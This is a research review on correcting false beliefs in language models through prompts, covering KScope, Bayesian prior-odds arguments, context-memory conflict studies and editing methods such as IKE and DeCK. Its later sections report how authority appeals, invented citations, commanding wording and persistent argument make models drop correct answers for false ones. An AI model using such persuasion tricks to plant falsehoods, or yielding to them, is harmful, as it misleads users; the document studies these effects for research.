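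The contrast in this experiment is much stronger than the one in KScope, because calling a claim an unverified rumour warns the reader against it, and the original KScope texts carried no such warning. On questions about countries and states, authority changed the model's choice in 45–49% of cases, but in only 7–12% when Shih and colleagues added redundant lines to the prompt. The speaker's stated confidence had almost no effect, since replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" shifted Qwen's choices by about one percentage point.

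A named source can matter without any such wording. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a made-up person, building or event, and attributed one or both tables to invented sources. When only one table had a source, all the models leaned towards it. When both had one, the models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, so these models respond to how often they read a claim as well as to who makes it. The subjects were invented, so the models had no earlier belief to give up. The results therefore show that a source alone can sway a model's choice between two texts, which is probably easier than overturning a consistent wrong answer.

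Instructions also have large effects by themselves. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence and changed only the instruction. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when instructed to rely on the document alone, and 6–71% of the time, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge. An instruction to use one source or the other can outweigh almost anything about the text itself. The stronger instruction in KScope could account for much of the benefit of the credibility treatment, although KScope only made a mild instruction firmer, while Jeripity Venkata compared two opposite ones.

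Together, these studies make it likely that both parts of the treatment contributed. They don't show how much each contributed, or whether the two parts affect a false belief differently from any other answer.

### Do the findings hold for other models?

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) supports KScope's most dependable finding, that length matters for every status. It padded exam questions with irrelevant text to a length of 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out all the evidence it needed for 970 of 1,000 questions, as many as in the short versions, but its reasoning got substantially worse. A long text can therefore do harm even when the model finds the right passage and has no false belief to correct. This suggests that shortening a text removes a general handicap, which would explain why constrained summaries helped with gaps and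 conflicts, but not why they didn't help with false beliefs.

The other preferences may depend on how developers train a model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) measured how well features such as length, fluency and words shared with the question predicted whether a model would use a text at successive stages of training. It covered four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on example answers, all four made more use of texts that were short, fluent and worded like the question. The models didn't become more accurate, so the preference seems to be a shortcut rather than a sign of better reading.

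The next stage trains a model to favour one response over another. This almost completely undid the preferences in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for texts that share words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, in which the favoured responses were sometimes easier to read or closer to the question than the rejected ones. The relationship was less regular on a set of claims to verify than on ordinary questions. If they are right, a ranking of features is specific to a training recipe, and there is no strong reason to expect the KScope rankings to hold for models trained differently.

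Such features may matter less in newer models. Jeripity Venkata also tested 450 trivia questions, each with one plain sentence that contradicted the true answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, so a shorter or better-sourced text could hardly raise the rate. The rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, followed by a statement that a new source contradicted it. This is closer to a user trying to correct a mistake in the middle of a conversation, and there the features of the text could still make a difference.

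These numbers come from a single-author preprint, and the sentences were far easier to read than a medical abstract. Both those sentences and the contextual claims in the authority experiment were false, so ignoring them was often correct. A true correction has the advantage of agreeing with the other things the model has learned about the subject. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models often encode the right answer even when they can't recall it, which could make a true correction easier to accept than a false claim. Experiments with false texts might therefore underestimate how well true ones work.

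Jeripity Venkata also points to coherence, which none of the eleven KScope features measures directly. In an earlier study that swapped a name in an existing passage, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In another that used fluent, purpose-written passages, they accepted the new answer about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to coherence, because the rest of an altered passage still fits the original name. The genuine texts in KScope would mostly have been coherent, so coherence probably doesn't explain the differences between statuses, but it could matter a great deal when someone writes a correction by editing an old document. He also cites a warning about authority, which is that assertive wording sways models in controlled tests but had almost no relation to whether they used real-world documents.

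None of these newer studies sorts a model's starting answers into the five statuses and then tests which true texts correct them. They support the general importance of length, sources and instructions, but add nothing to Xiao and colleagues' evidence on the specific claim about false beliefs. *Know More, Know Clearer* tailors its search query to the status it diagnoses, but it has no separate class for false beliefs, so it can't show whether they need different texts from gaps in knowledge.

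### When the text may be wrong

All of the KScope treatments rely on the text being right. Xiao and colleagues relaxed this condition in an additional test, described in their conference slides, by pairing HotpotQA questions with retrieved Wikipedia articles instead of the selected sentences. Far fewer updates succeeded. When the articles lacked the evidence, models either declined to answer or settled on a wrong answer, so a poor text can cause the kind of error these treatments are meant to correct.

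Real search results are often poor. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 70% of the passages from a commercial search engine didn't contain the answer. When the passage and the model disagreed, the model was right 47.4% of the time. Telling the model to trust the context over its memory would therefore have discarded a right answer in nearly half of those cases.

The wording of a prompt can be enough to make a model replace a right answer with a false one from a text. *FutureBench* (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary. The model correctly answered Xavier Becerra without any text, and again under an ordinary prompt with a text that falsely named Julian Castro. Under a differently worded prompt with the same text, labelled "Verify", it switched to Castro. In 31 similar cases, chosen because the model had made the same switch,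 it gave the false answer again in 27 when asked to explain itself. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

It would be safer to use the credibility treatment only on false beliefs, where it seems to help most. But KScope needs an answer key to tell a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one, and someone who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Without the key, a user would have to put the instruction to trust the text before every question the model answers consistently, including the many it already gets right.

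## Why does a confident wrong answer resist correct evidence?

Xiao and colleagues suspect that false beliefs and knowledge gaps respond to different features of a text. A simpler explanation is that the same evidence works on both, but a false belief needs more of it because the right answer starts further behind the wrong one in probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much more.

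### Prior odds

If an answer has a probability of 0.05, the odds on it are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Prior odds are the odds before reading a text, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of the evidence

The weight of the evidence is also a logarithm, in this case of how many times more probable the text is if the answer is right than if it is wrong.

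Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a passage favours the right one by 9 to 1 over each of the others. Updating multiplies the prior probability of the right answer by 9, leaves the other two as they are, and then rescales all three to add up to 1.

| Starting point | Before (right / wrong / other wrong) | After the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge gap | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.82 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
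| Mild false belief | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.23 / 0.08 |
| Firm false belief | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.64 / 0.04 |
| Conflict between two wrong answers | 0.05 / 0.475 / 0.475 | 0.32 / 0.34 / 0.34 |

In every row, the passage multiplies the odds on the right answer by nine. That fills the gap and overturns the mild false belief, but the firm one remains the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.64. Raising the right answer from 0.05 to 0.82 would require multiplying its odds by about 85. A second, independent passage of the same strength would nearly be enough, since 9 × 9 = 81. If both passages copied the same original, the second would add nothing.

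In the last two rows, the right answer ends with the same probability, 0.32. When a passage supports the right answer equally strongly against every alternative, that answer's final probability depends only on its starting probability. High confidence in a wrong answer matters because it leaves little probability for the right one. This fits Sok and colleagues' finding that a cue worked more often when the model had already ranked the right answer highly.

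Suppose the passage states its answer plainly, but its source is right 82% of the time and divides its errors equally between the two wrong answers. The passage then favors its answer over either wrong one by 0.82 to 0.09, or about 9 to 1. Rewriting it can't raise that ratio unless the new version makes the source seem more reliable. For a plain statement to reach 85 to 1, its source has to be right about 98% of the time.

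How hard a false belief is to correct also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday gives the right date a probability of about 0.003, far below the 0.05 in the firm false belief. But a date from the same source, which is right 82% of the time, multiplies the odds of that date by about 1,600, because an error could have fallen on any of 364 other dates. That would raise the probability to 0.82 for the model that didn't know the birthday, and to 0.99 for a model that started at 0.05. A firm false belief should therefore be harder to correct on questions with few options, like those in KScope. On open questions, one plain statement should correct it, unless the model gives the right answer almost no chance or the source is likely to make the same mistake as the model.

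### Do models add up evidence this way?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this formula to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They filled the prompt with up to 128 questions, each already answered as someone with a particular trait would answer it, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same way. Without steering, their formula is

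log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. Steering shifts the log odds by a constant, as if the prior had changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that the researchers had kept out of the fit.

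If models treat facts in the same way, a right answer with a low prior needs many more examples. To reach even odds, it has to overcome odds of 2 to 1 in the knowledge gap above and 19 to 1 in the firm false belief, which is about 4.2 times as much on the log scale. The false belief would therefore need 4.2 times as many examples as the knowledge gap if every example counted fully. With α at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it would need 18 times as many.

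Evidence can also build up with little visible effect. If the natural log odds start at −6, the first half of the evidence needed for even odds raises the probability from 0.2% to 4.7%, and the second half raises it to 50%. The models in the experiment followed this pattern, with a slow start, a sudden rise and then a plateau. A correction that changes only a few replies in a hundred may therefore have already moved the model a good part of the way towards even odds.

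In these experiments, Bigelow and colleagues tested personas and, in one case, sentiment labels with their meanings swapped, but not single facts. The examples in each prompt also differed from one another, whereas a correction is usually one statement, perhaps with a few restatements. The formula describes averages over many questions and may not hold for an individual question.

A model could also copy an answer from a text without weighing anything. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of nouns generated by random walks over a hidden grid or ring of words. A model can predict the next noun fairly well by repeating pairs it has already seen. But when the researchers transplanted internal activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model also favoured grid pairs that had never appeared in the ring prompt, which copying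 alone can't explain. This effect emerged only in later layers. The researchers conclude that copying and inference probably operate together. To the extent that a model copies, its prior matters little, and a false belief should be no harder to correct than a gap in its knowledge.

### Equal answers can move differently

The calculation above treats the model's answer distribution as its prior. That is risky, because two models that give the same answers now may respond differently to new evidence.

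A belief based on more evidence changes less when new evidence arrives, as coin tosses show. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5. After sixteen more tosses with only four heads, the first estimate drops to 0.30 and the second to 0.43. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

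One experiment tested whether language models keep track of the weight of evidence behind an estimate. Each model read either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a summary with the counts, which should have exactly the same effect. In cases where the model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02, the researchers added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did both move equally.

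Larger models came no closer to the correct weight. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a record, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the 64 tosses counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either form. Li and colleagues also briefly tested three current commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

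An ideal reasoner choosing among three fixed answers has no prior information beyond their probabilities, here 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Estimating a coin's bias is different, because the same prediction can be based on two tosses or forty. The coin results therefore don't refute the three-option calculation, but they suggest that a model's current replies are a poor guide to how it will update. If a model answers each of two questions wrongly 90 times in 100, one wrong answer could still be much easier to change than the other.

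An alternative is to measure directly how far texts move a model. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for this. The persuasion score of a text is

Σ p(a | text, question) × log [p(a | text, question) / p(a | question)]

with one term for each possible answer a. It is zero if the text leaves the answer distribution unchanged. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many texts. In the table above, the passage scores 0.50 on the knowledge gap and 0.37 on the firm false belief, using natural logarithms. A text strong enough to lift the firm false belief to 0.82 would score about 2, because it has to move the distribution much further.

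The persuasion score doesn't measure the direction of a shift, so a text that strengthens a false belief can score as high as one that weakens it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that measures how far a text shifts the answers towards a chosen target, which for corrections would be the right answer.

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models, an older family with up to 12 billion parameters, on questions about real and invented people and things. In the model they examined most closely, questions about names that were common in the training text had lower susceptibility, meaning the answers were harder to shift, as the prior-odds account predicts. However, a model is also more likely to be right about familiar subjects.

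### Do firmly held answers resist more?

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) compared new information with contradictory information. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and then asked whether one thing causes another. Some premises added new information. For example, the models were told that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, then asked whether heavy rain improves his health. They got 60–75% of these questions right. Other premises contradicted what the models had learned. For example, they were told that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether it helps cacti grow. They scored near 50% on these questions, which is what guessing would achieve.

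Yamin and colleagues regard added information as a weaker version of contradiction, since a model probably has some expectation that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables. That view fits less easily with their finding that training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on added information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. The task also differs from an ordinary correction because the model had to combine the premise with a second fact, and because the contradictory premises were false, so the model had to overcome a correct prior.

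Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly in 32 attempts without a passage. They then supplied passages with a date moved by 20 to 200 years. As the changes grew, the models quickly stopped following the passages on questions they had answered correctly at least 85% of the time. On questions they had rarely or never answered correctly, the models followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even with the largest changes.

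The "never" group in this study includes both guesses and false beliefs, because Zhou and colleagues counted only right answers. It probably contains few firm false beliefs, because more than 88% of the answers that models gave with a confidence of at least 0.90 were to questions they reliably got right. The group's high rate therefore mainly shows how models respond to a text when they don't know the answer.

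More recent models show a similar pattern under some conditions. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each of 450 trivia facts was. When the false sentence was the only context, popularity made little difference for four of the five models. When the prompt also included the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 95% of the least popular facts and 71% of the most popular, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, at about 95% for both groups. In the fitted regressions, a tenfold increase in page views was associated with roughly 58–69% lower odds of following the sentence.

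He had expected wrong answers to be more resistant than right ones because he thought models would be overconfident about them. In a version where the prompt reminded the model of its answer, Llama 4 Maverick's wrong answers were less resistant. It followed the new sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference; GPT-5.5's rates, for example, were 98.3% and 98.2%. The wrong answers again include guesses, which would lower the average resistance.

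Together, these comparisons are fairly good evidence that models are less likely to accept a false text when they already answer the question correctly without it. A false belief could be hard to change for the same reason, if the error appeared often enough in the training data. But a test of this has to start with a question the model gets wrong and supply a text with the right answer.

### What happened with real documents

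*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tested whether models keep a wrong answer after seeing a document that contradicts it. The researchers first asked questions from six question sets without a document, and selected the wrong answers that the matching document contradicted. They then asked those questions again with the document in the prompt. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. On average, Llama and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time and gave a new wrong answer about 21% of the time.

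For the average wrong answer, resistance to the evidence was a minor problem, smaller than misreading it. This also fits the birthday example, since most of these questions had many possible answers, and a document that names one of them is strong evidence.

The low average doesn't rule out resistant false beliefs, because the researchers didn't sort the wrong answers by how consistently the model gave them. Llama2-7B kept 1.6% of its wrong answers on average and Mixtral 2.2%. If one wrong answer in ten was a firm false belief, and only those were kept, the models would have kept 16–22% of their firm false beliefs. The study also counted an answer as kept only if its wording was identical. A change from "Beyoncé" to "Beyoncé Knowles" would have counted as a new wrong answer, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

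*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found similar rates for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their answer in 4–7% of cases and followed the document in 79–90%. For example, GPT-4o first gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in certain adult patients as 20 mg, then changed its answer to 30 mg after reading the correct figure.

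The same models gave up right answers less often, keeping them in 21–59% of cases when the document was wrong. Part of this difference comes from how implausible some of the wrong documents were, with doses ten times too high or a city called "Simpsonsopolis". Wu and colleagues also found that the more probable a model's original answer was, the less often it switched to the one in the document. This held for all six subjects and is the pattern that prior odds would produce, but it doesn't distinguish confident errors from confident knowledge.

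### When the text contains the old answer

The 2024 experiment with real documents also examined common features of the wrong answers that persisted despite correct evidence. One question asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model answered "Beyoncé" both with and without the document.

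Parametric bias is a model's greater tendency to keep its wrong answer when that answer also appears in the document. In the cases where Llama2-7B kept its answer, the document contained that answer 32–88% of the time, compared with 5–28% across all the conflicts. The model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its answer when the document contained it.

This correlation has another possible explanation. A document that mentions several performers is harder to read correctly, and its names are also likely to be the ones a model would have guessed. The researchers therefore changed the documents, first disguising the old answer by replacing its first token with a space. The models then kept their answer at most 1.8 percentage points less often, but they mostly switched to another wrong answer and didn't become more accurate. Poor reading was therefore probably part of the problem,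 although the damaged text may also have contributed to the errors.

Adding the model's old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept rose from 0.4% to 12%, and its correct updates fell by 13 percentage points. Across all six sets, the share it kept rose by 4 to 12 points. Some of this effect could come from the model copying any name that appears next to the question. Putting a different wrong name in the same place would show how much.

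Prior odds can account for parametric bias if mentioning an answer counts as weak evidence for it. Suppose the passage from the table also mentions the model's favoured wrong answer, so that the passage favours the truth over that answer by only 3 to 1, but still favours the truth over the third option by 9 to 1. The right answer then ends with a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.82 if the model starts from a knowledge gap, and 0.14 instead of 0.32 if it starts from the firm false belief.

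### A stronger prior or a different sensitivity?

If resistance depends only on prior odds, improving a text should add the same amount to the log odds whatever the model believed beforehand. Each feature of the text should have the same relative importance whether the model starts with a false belief or no belief. Two questions should respond alike if the right answer starts with the same probability, whether the remaining probability is on one wrong answer or spread over several. Enough evidence of any kind should eventually correct a false belief.

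If false beliefs are instead sensitive to different features from gaps, some improvements, however large, would help with gaps but do little for false beliefs. Others, such as information about the source, would add more to the log odds for a false belief than for a gap. The model would then respond differently to questions with equal starting probabilities, depending on whether it favoured one wrong answer.

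Success rates alone can't separate these hypotheses, because the same change in log odds can produce different changes in probability. Doubling the strength of a passage from 9:1 to 18:1 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.82 to 0.90 for the knowledge gap, and from 0.32 to 0.49 for the firm false belief. If the right answer had a probability of 0.001 before the passage, the same doubling would raise it from 0.009 to 0.018, a change few experiments would detect.

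In KScope, shorter, clearer texts helped with every knowledge status except false beliefs, where credibility information helped. A single scale can reproduce this main pattern. Suppose a muddled passage multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 3, a clear one by 9, and a clear one from a highly reliable source by 85. These values are invented, but the rest follows from Bayes' rule.

| Passage | Right answer, from a knowledge gap | Right answer, from a firm false belief |
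| --- | --- | --- |
| Muddled (3 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Clear (9 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Clear, highly reliable source (85 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Clearer writing makes the right answer much more likely when the model has a knowledge gap, but when the model holds a firm false belief, the wrong answer stays ahead. KScope would therefore count both updates as failures, even though clearer writing tripled the odds of the right answer. Adding the reliable source then puts the right answer ahead. Someone looking only at success rates could conclude that false beliefs respond to credibility and not to clarity, even though each improvement added the same amount to the log odds in both columns.

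The single scale is therefore the better starting assumption, because it needs only one mechanism and we would expect it to produce the gradual effects of confidence and popularity. But it doesn't explain everything. Li and colleagues found that changing the form of the same evidence can make it count for more in one model and less in another, so a text doesn't have one fixed weight. Its weight might also depend on whether the model already has a firm answer, which would make the second hypothesis at least partly right.

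## How should a correction be written into the prompt?

If a false belief is hard to correct mainly because the model initially gives the right answer a low probability, we can help a correction by making the prompt's text influence the output more or the model's old answer influence it less. Researchers have tried the first mostly through wording and worked examples, and the second by changing how the software picks each next word.

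### Worked examples

The simplest way to correct a model in the prompt is to state the right fact before the question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares this with in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which also shows the model up to 32 examples of how to treat a new fact. Some examples teach the model to copy the fact, others to apply it to a reworded question, and others to keep its existing answer when the question is about a different fact.

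Suppose a model wrongly believes that Marie Curie won the first Nobel Prize in physics. A short IKE prompt could look like this, with the last line left for the model to complete:

| Line of the prompt | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| New Fact: The capital of Australia is Lima. Prompt: The capital of Australia is Lima | copy |
| New Fact: *Emma* was written by Charles Dickens. Prompt: The author of *Emma* is Charles Dickens | update |
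| New Fact: The official language of France is English. Prompt: The official language of Monaco is French | retain |
| New Fact: The first Nobel Prize in physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen. Prompt: The first person to win the Nobel Prize in physics was | the real correction |

The facts in the first three lines are deliberately false. A model that has already learned about Canberra could complete a true example without using the new fact, so the example would teach it little. Zheng and colleagues took their examples from CounterFact, a large set of test edits that replace a true fact with a false one. They chose the examples most similar to the fact they wanted to change and put the closest one last.

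These are their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| | No correction | Bare fact | Fact with 32 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New answer beats the old one, original wording | 16% | 99.7% | 100% |
| New answer beats the old one, reworded question | 16% | 91% | 95% |
| A neighbouring fact keeps its answer | 83% | 38% | 77% |

The second row measures generalisation, or how well a correction holds when the question is reworded. The third measures locality, or how well the correction leaves unrelated answers unchanged. The neighbouring facts are a hard test of locality because they share the old answer, as Monaco shares French with France. The RippleEdits benchmark tests facts that should change along with the corrected one, which neither row covers.

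Stating the bare fact was enough to change the answer, but it also changed answers about neighbouring facts. Adding examples mostly prevented this. OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, so size alone didn't solve the problem. Both models are several years old, though, and a current model trained to follow instructions may not need 32 examples to keep a correction about France from changing its answers about Monaco.

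### Discounting the old answer

For some facts, a model keeps its old answer even when the prompt plainly contradicts it. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call these facts "stubborn knowledge" and report that the new answer often scores only slightly below the old one. In one test, they told Llama-2-7B that the official language of France is English. A model scores every candidate for the next word, and the difference between two scores is the log odds between those words. The statement cut the lead of "French" over "English" from 7.06 to 0.52. "French" went from being about 1,160 times as probable as "English" to 1.7 times as probable, but it still ranked first.

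Their method, DeCK, runs the model on the question twice, with the new fact in the prompt and without it. It then picks the word with the highest value of

log p(word, with the fact) − γ log p(word, without the fact)

where γ is 0.2 in their experiments. In the French example, the log odds for "English" become −0.52 + 0.2 × 7.06 = 0.90, which makes it 2.4 times as probable as "French". DeCK has two further parts, which this calculation leaves out. It raises the scores of words related to the new fact, and it drops any word with less than 1% of the top word's probability, because otherwise a nonsense word could win just by having been very improbable without the fact.

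By Bayes' rule, subtracting a fifth of the prior log odds has the same effect as starting with a prior that is a fifth weaker. This changes nothing for a knowledge gap, where the model starts with no preference between the answers, but it changes a lot for a firm false belief. DeCK therefore helps more when the model holds the old answer more firmly, and nobody has to determine beforehand whether the model has a gap or a false belief.

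Bi and colleagues tested DeCK on questions that chain several facts, at least one of which the prompt had changed. Adding DeCK to IKE raised accuracy from 32% to 55% in Llama-3-8B, from 34% to 47% in Mistral-7B and from 85% to 91% in Llama-2-7B. Some of the original errors may have been reasoning errors, since the questions needed more than one step. DeCK needs the model's next-word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

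A more serious drawback is that it discounts a correct prior as readily as a false one. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested two related methods, CAD and AdaCAD, on 267 questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without context but for which the context gave a wrong answer. The model answered wrongly 20% of the time with ordinary prompting, 48% with CAD, and 70% with AdaCAD. When the context was right, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods compared.

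### When the outdated text is still there

A correction often has to appear alongside the document it corrects. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied this in systems that save a model's internal state after it reads a document, so the model doesn't have to reread the document for each question. When a fact changes, the fix that takes the least computation is to leave the saved state unchanged and add a correction next to it.

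Each test used a one-sentence correction and a text of about 6,000 tokens on invented people and projects, in which one fact was out of date. The questions required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly from an up-to-date text and wrongly from the outdated one.

The model used the correction on only about a third of these questions. Pasting the correction in as text worked about as well as adding it to the saved state. The model used the correction less often when other updates surrounded it, and with 512 updates in total, it did so on less than a tenth of the questions. Padding of the same length that revised nothing caused a much smaller drop, so the competing revisions were the main cause.

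Shepard then kept the correction the same and changed its form.

| Form of the correction | Share of questions on which the model used it |
| --- | --- |
| The new value with a label, but no mention of what it answers | 11% |
| A realistic sentence in the style of the document | about 34% |
| The bare revised fact | 44% |
| A template that states the question, then the "verified current finding" | 92% |
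| Ordinary prose that names the question | 93% |

Naming the question in the update had by far the largest effect. This may help partly because the update pairs the whole question with its answer, so the model doesn't have to combine anything. But when Shepard put a false value into the template, the model adopted it on 88% of the questions and never gave the true answer. The model evidently followed the update because of its form, and whether the update was true made hardly any difference.

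The wording tests used a single update and mainly one model, although a smaller check on Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. The facts were invented, so the old answer came from the text rather than the model's weights, and the result applies most directly to outdated context. It is consistent with the evidence on parametric bias, where models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the document mentioned it. Both findings suggest replacing an outdated passage where possible instead of adding a correction after it, because the model may still use the old answer.

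An earlier wrong answer in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used arguments to make small models abandon correct answers, then asked the question again. Llama-3.2-3B returned to the right answer in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument was still in the prompt, and in 42 of 46 when the prompt kept only the original question and a neutral reply before the repeated question. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested this way showed no significant difference. For some models, it may be better to start a new conversation with the correction than to add it to the old one.

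### Would a wrong correction have done as well?

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, corrected models in the middle of an answer. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, for example by giving a wrong birthplace and then describing a childhood there. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, put the right one in its place and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

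This is not good evidence that the truth puts a model back on track, because replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 55% had no later errors after the right fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. A sample of this size could have missed a small advantage for the right fact, perhaps up to five percentage points, but not one large enough to explain a drop of 44.

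When asked directly, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly, so the inserted fact can't have helped them use information they already had. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may interrupt a chain in which one invention leads to another, or that some later errors were separate inventions that a new opening happens to make less likely. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

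A correction can appear to work for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Testing for this requires a false correction that matches the true one in wording, length and position. If the model accepts both equally often, the experiment has measured how readily it follows text. This readiness is still useful to someone who knows the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a true correction from a false one.

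Few of the results so far pass this test. In Shepard's experiment, the true and false versions of the template differed by about five percentage points. IKE and DeCK were tested on counterfactual edits, so their success rates measure compliance by design. Every text in KScope's main experiments supported the right answer, so the credibility information that helped with false beliefs there might have made the models equally ready to accept a false text.

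### Persuasive wording helps false corrections too

Most of the evidence on which phrasings persuade a model comes from false claims. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* compared 19 ways of stating the same false fact in 16 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly. Appeals to authority, formal language, commands such as "Remember that…" and the tone an adult might use with a small child were more persuasive than average. Questions, statements with "might" and reports of what somebody believes were less persuasive. Adding "definitely" had no clear effect.

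One of the appeals to authority was "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." The World Factbook contains no such claim, but a model that can't look it up has only the prompt, where an invented citation looks the same as a real one.

Persistence can also change a model's answer. Dutta and colleagues contradicted a correct answer, confidently asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally cited an authority. Eight small open models dropped their answers on 52–96% of the questions they had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. Larger Qwen models did so less often. On the questions that all three sizes had answered correctly, the rate was 45 percentage points lower for the 9-billion-parameter model than for the 2-billion-parameter one.

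Plausible false text can still mislead much stronger models. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, wrote documents supporting believable wrong answers to advanced questions in health, economics and psychology. All five models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Claude and Gemini, normally got these questions right. With a document in the prompt, most of their answers followed it, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the others. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models warned about them least often.

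Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the reply. Asking a model to report any disagreement between a correction and its own answer would let the user check, but it may not improve the answers, since the evidence is only a correlation.

### How much should the model trust the context?

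A prompt can also instruct a model to question the context it is given. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini-2.5-Flash passages with deliberate errors. Telling the model to use the context, but to override it where it conflicted with established facts, raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy reached 78.1% with a longer procedure, in which the model wrote down the context's answer and its own, found the claim on which they differed and then decided. The gains came mostly from passages with swapped names or logical contradictions, and changed dates showed little or no improvement. Gemini had also written the faulty passages, which may have affected the results. In three Claude models, the longer procedure added only two to five points.

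An instruction to check the prompt for errors could easily backfire when the prompt contains a correction to a false belief. The model has to check the correction against what it takes to be true, including the false belief. The more firmly it holds that belief, the more a true correction looks like an error.

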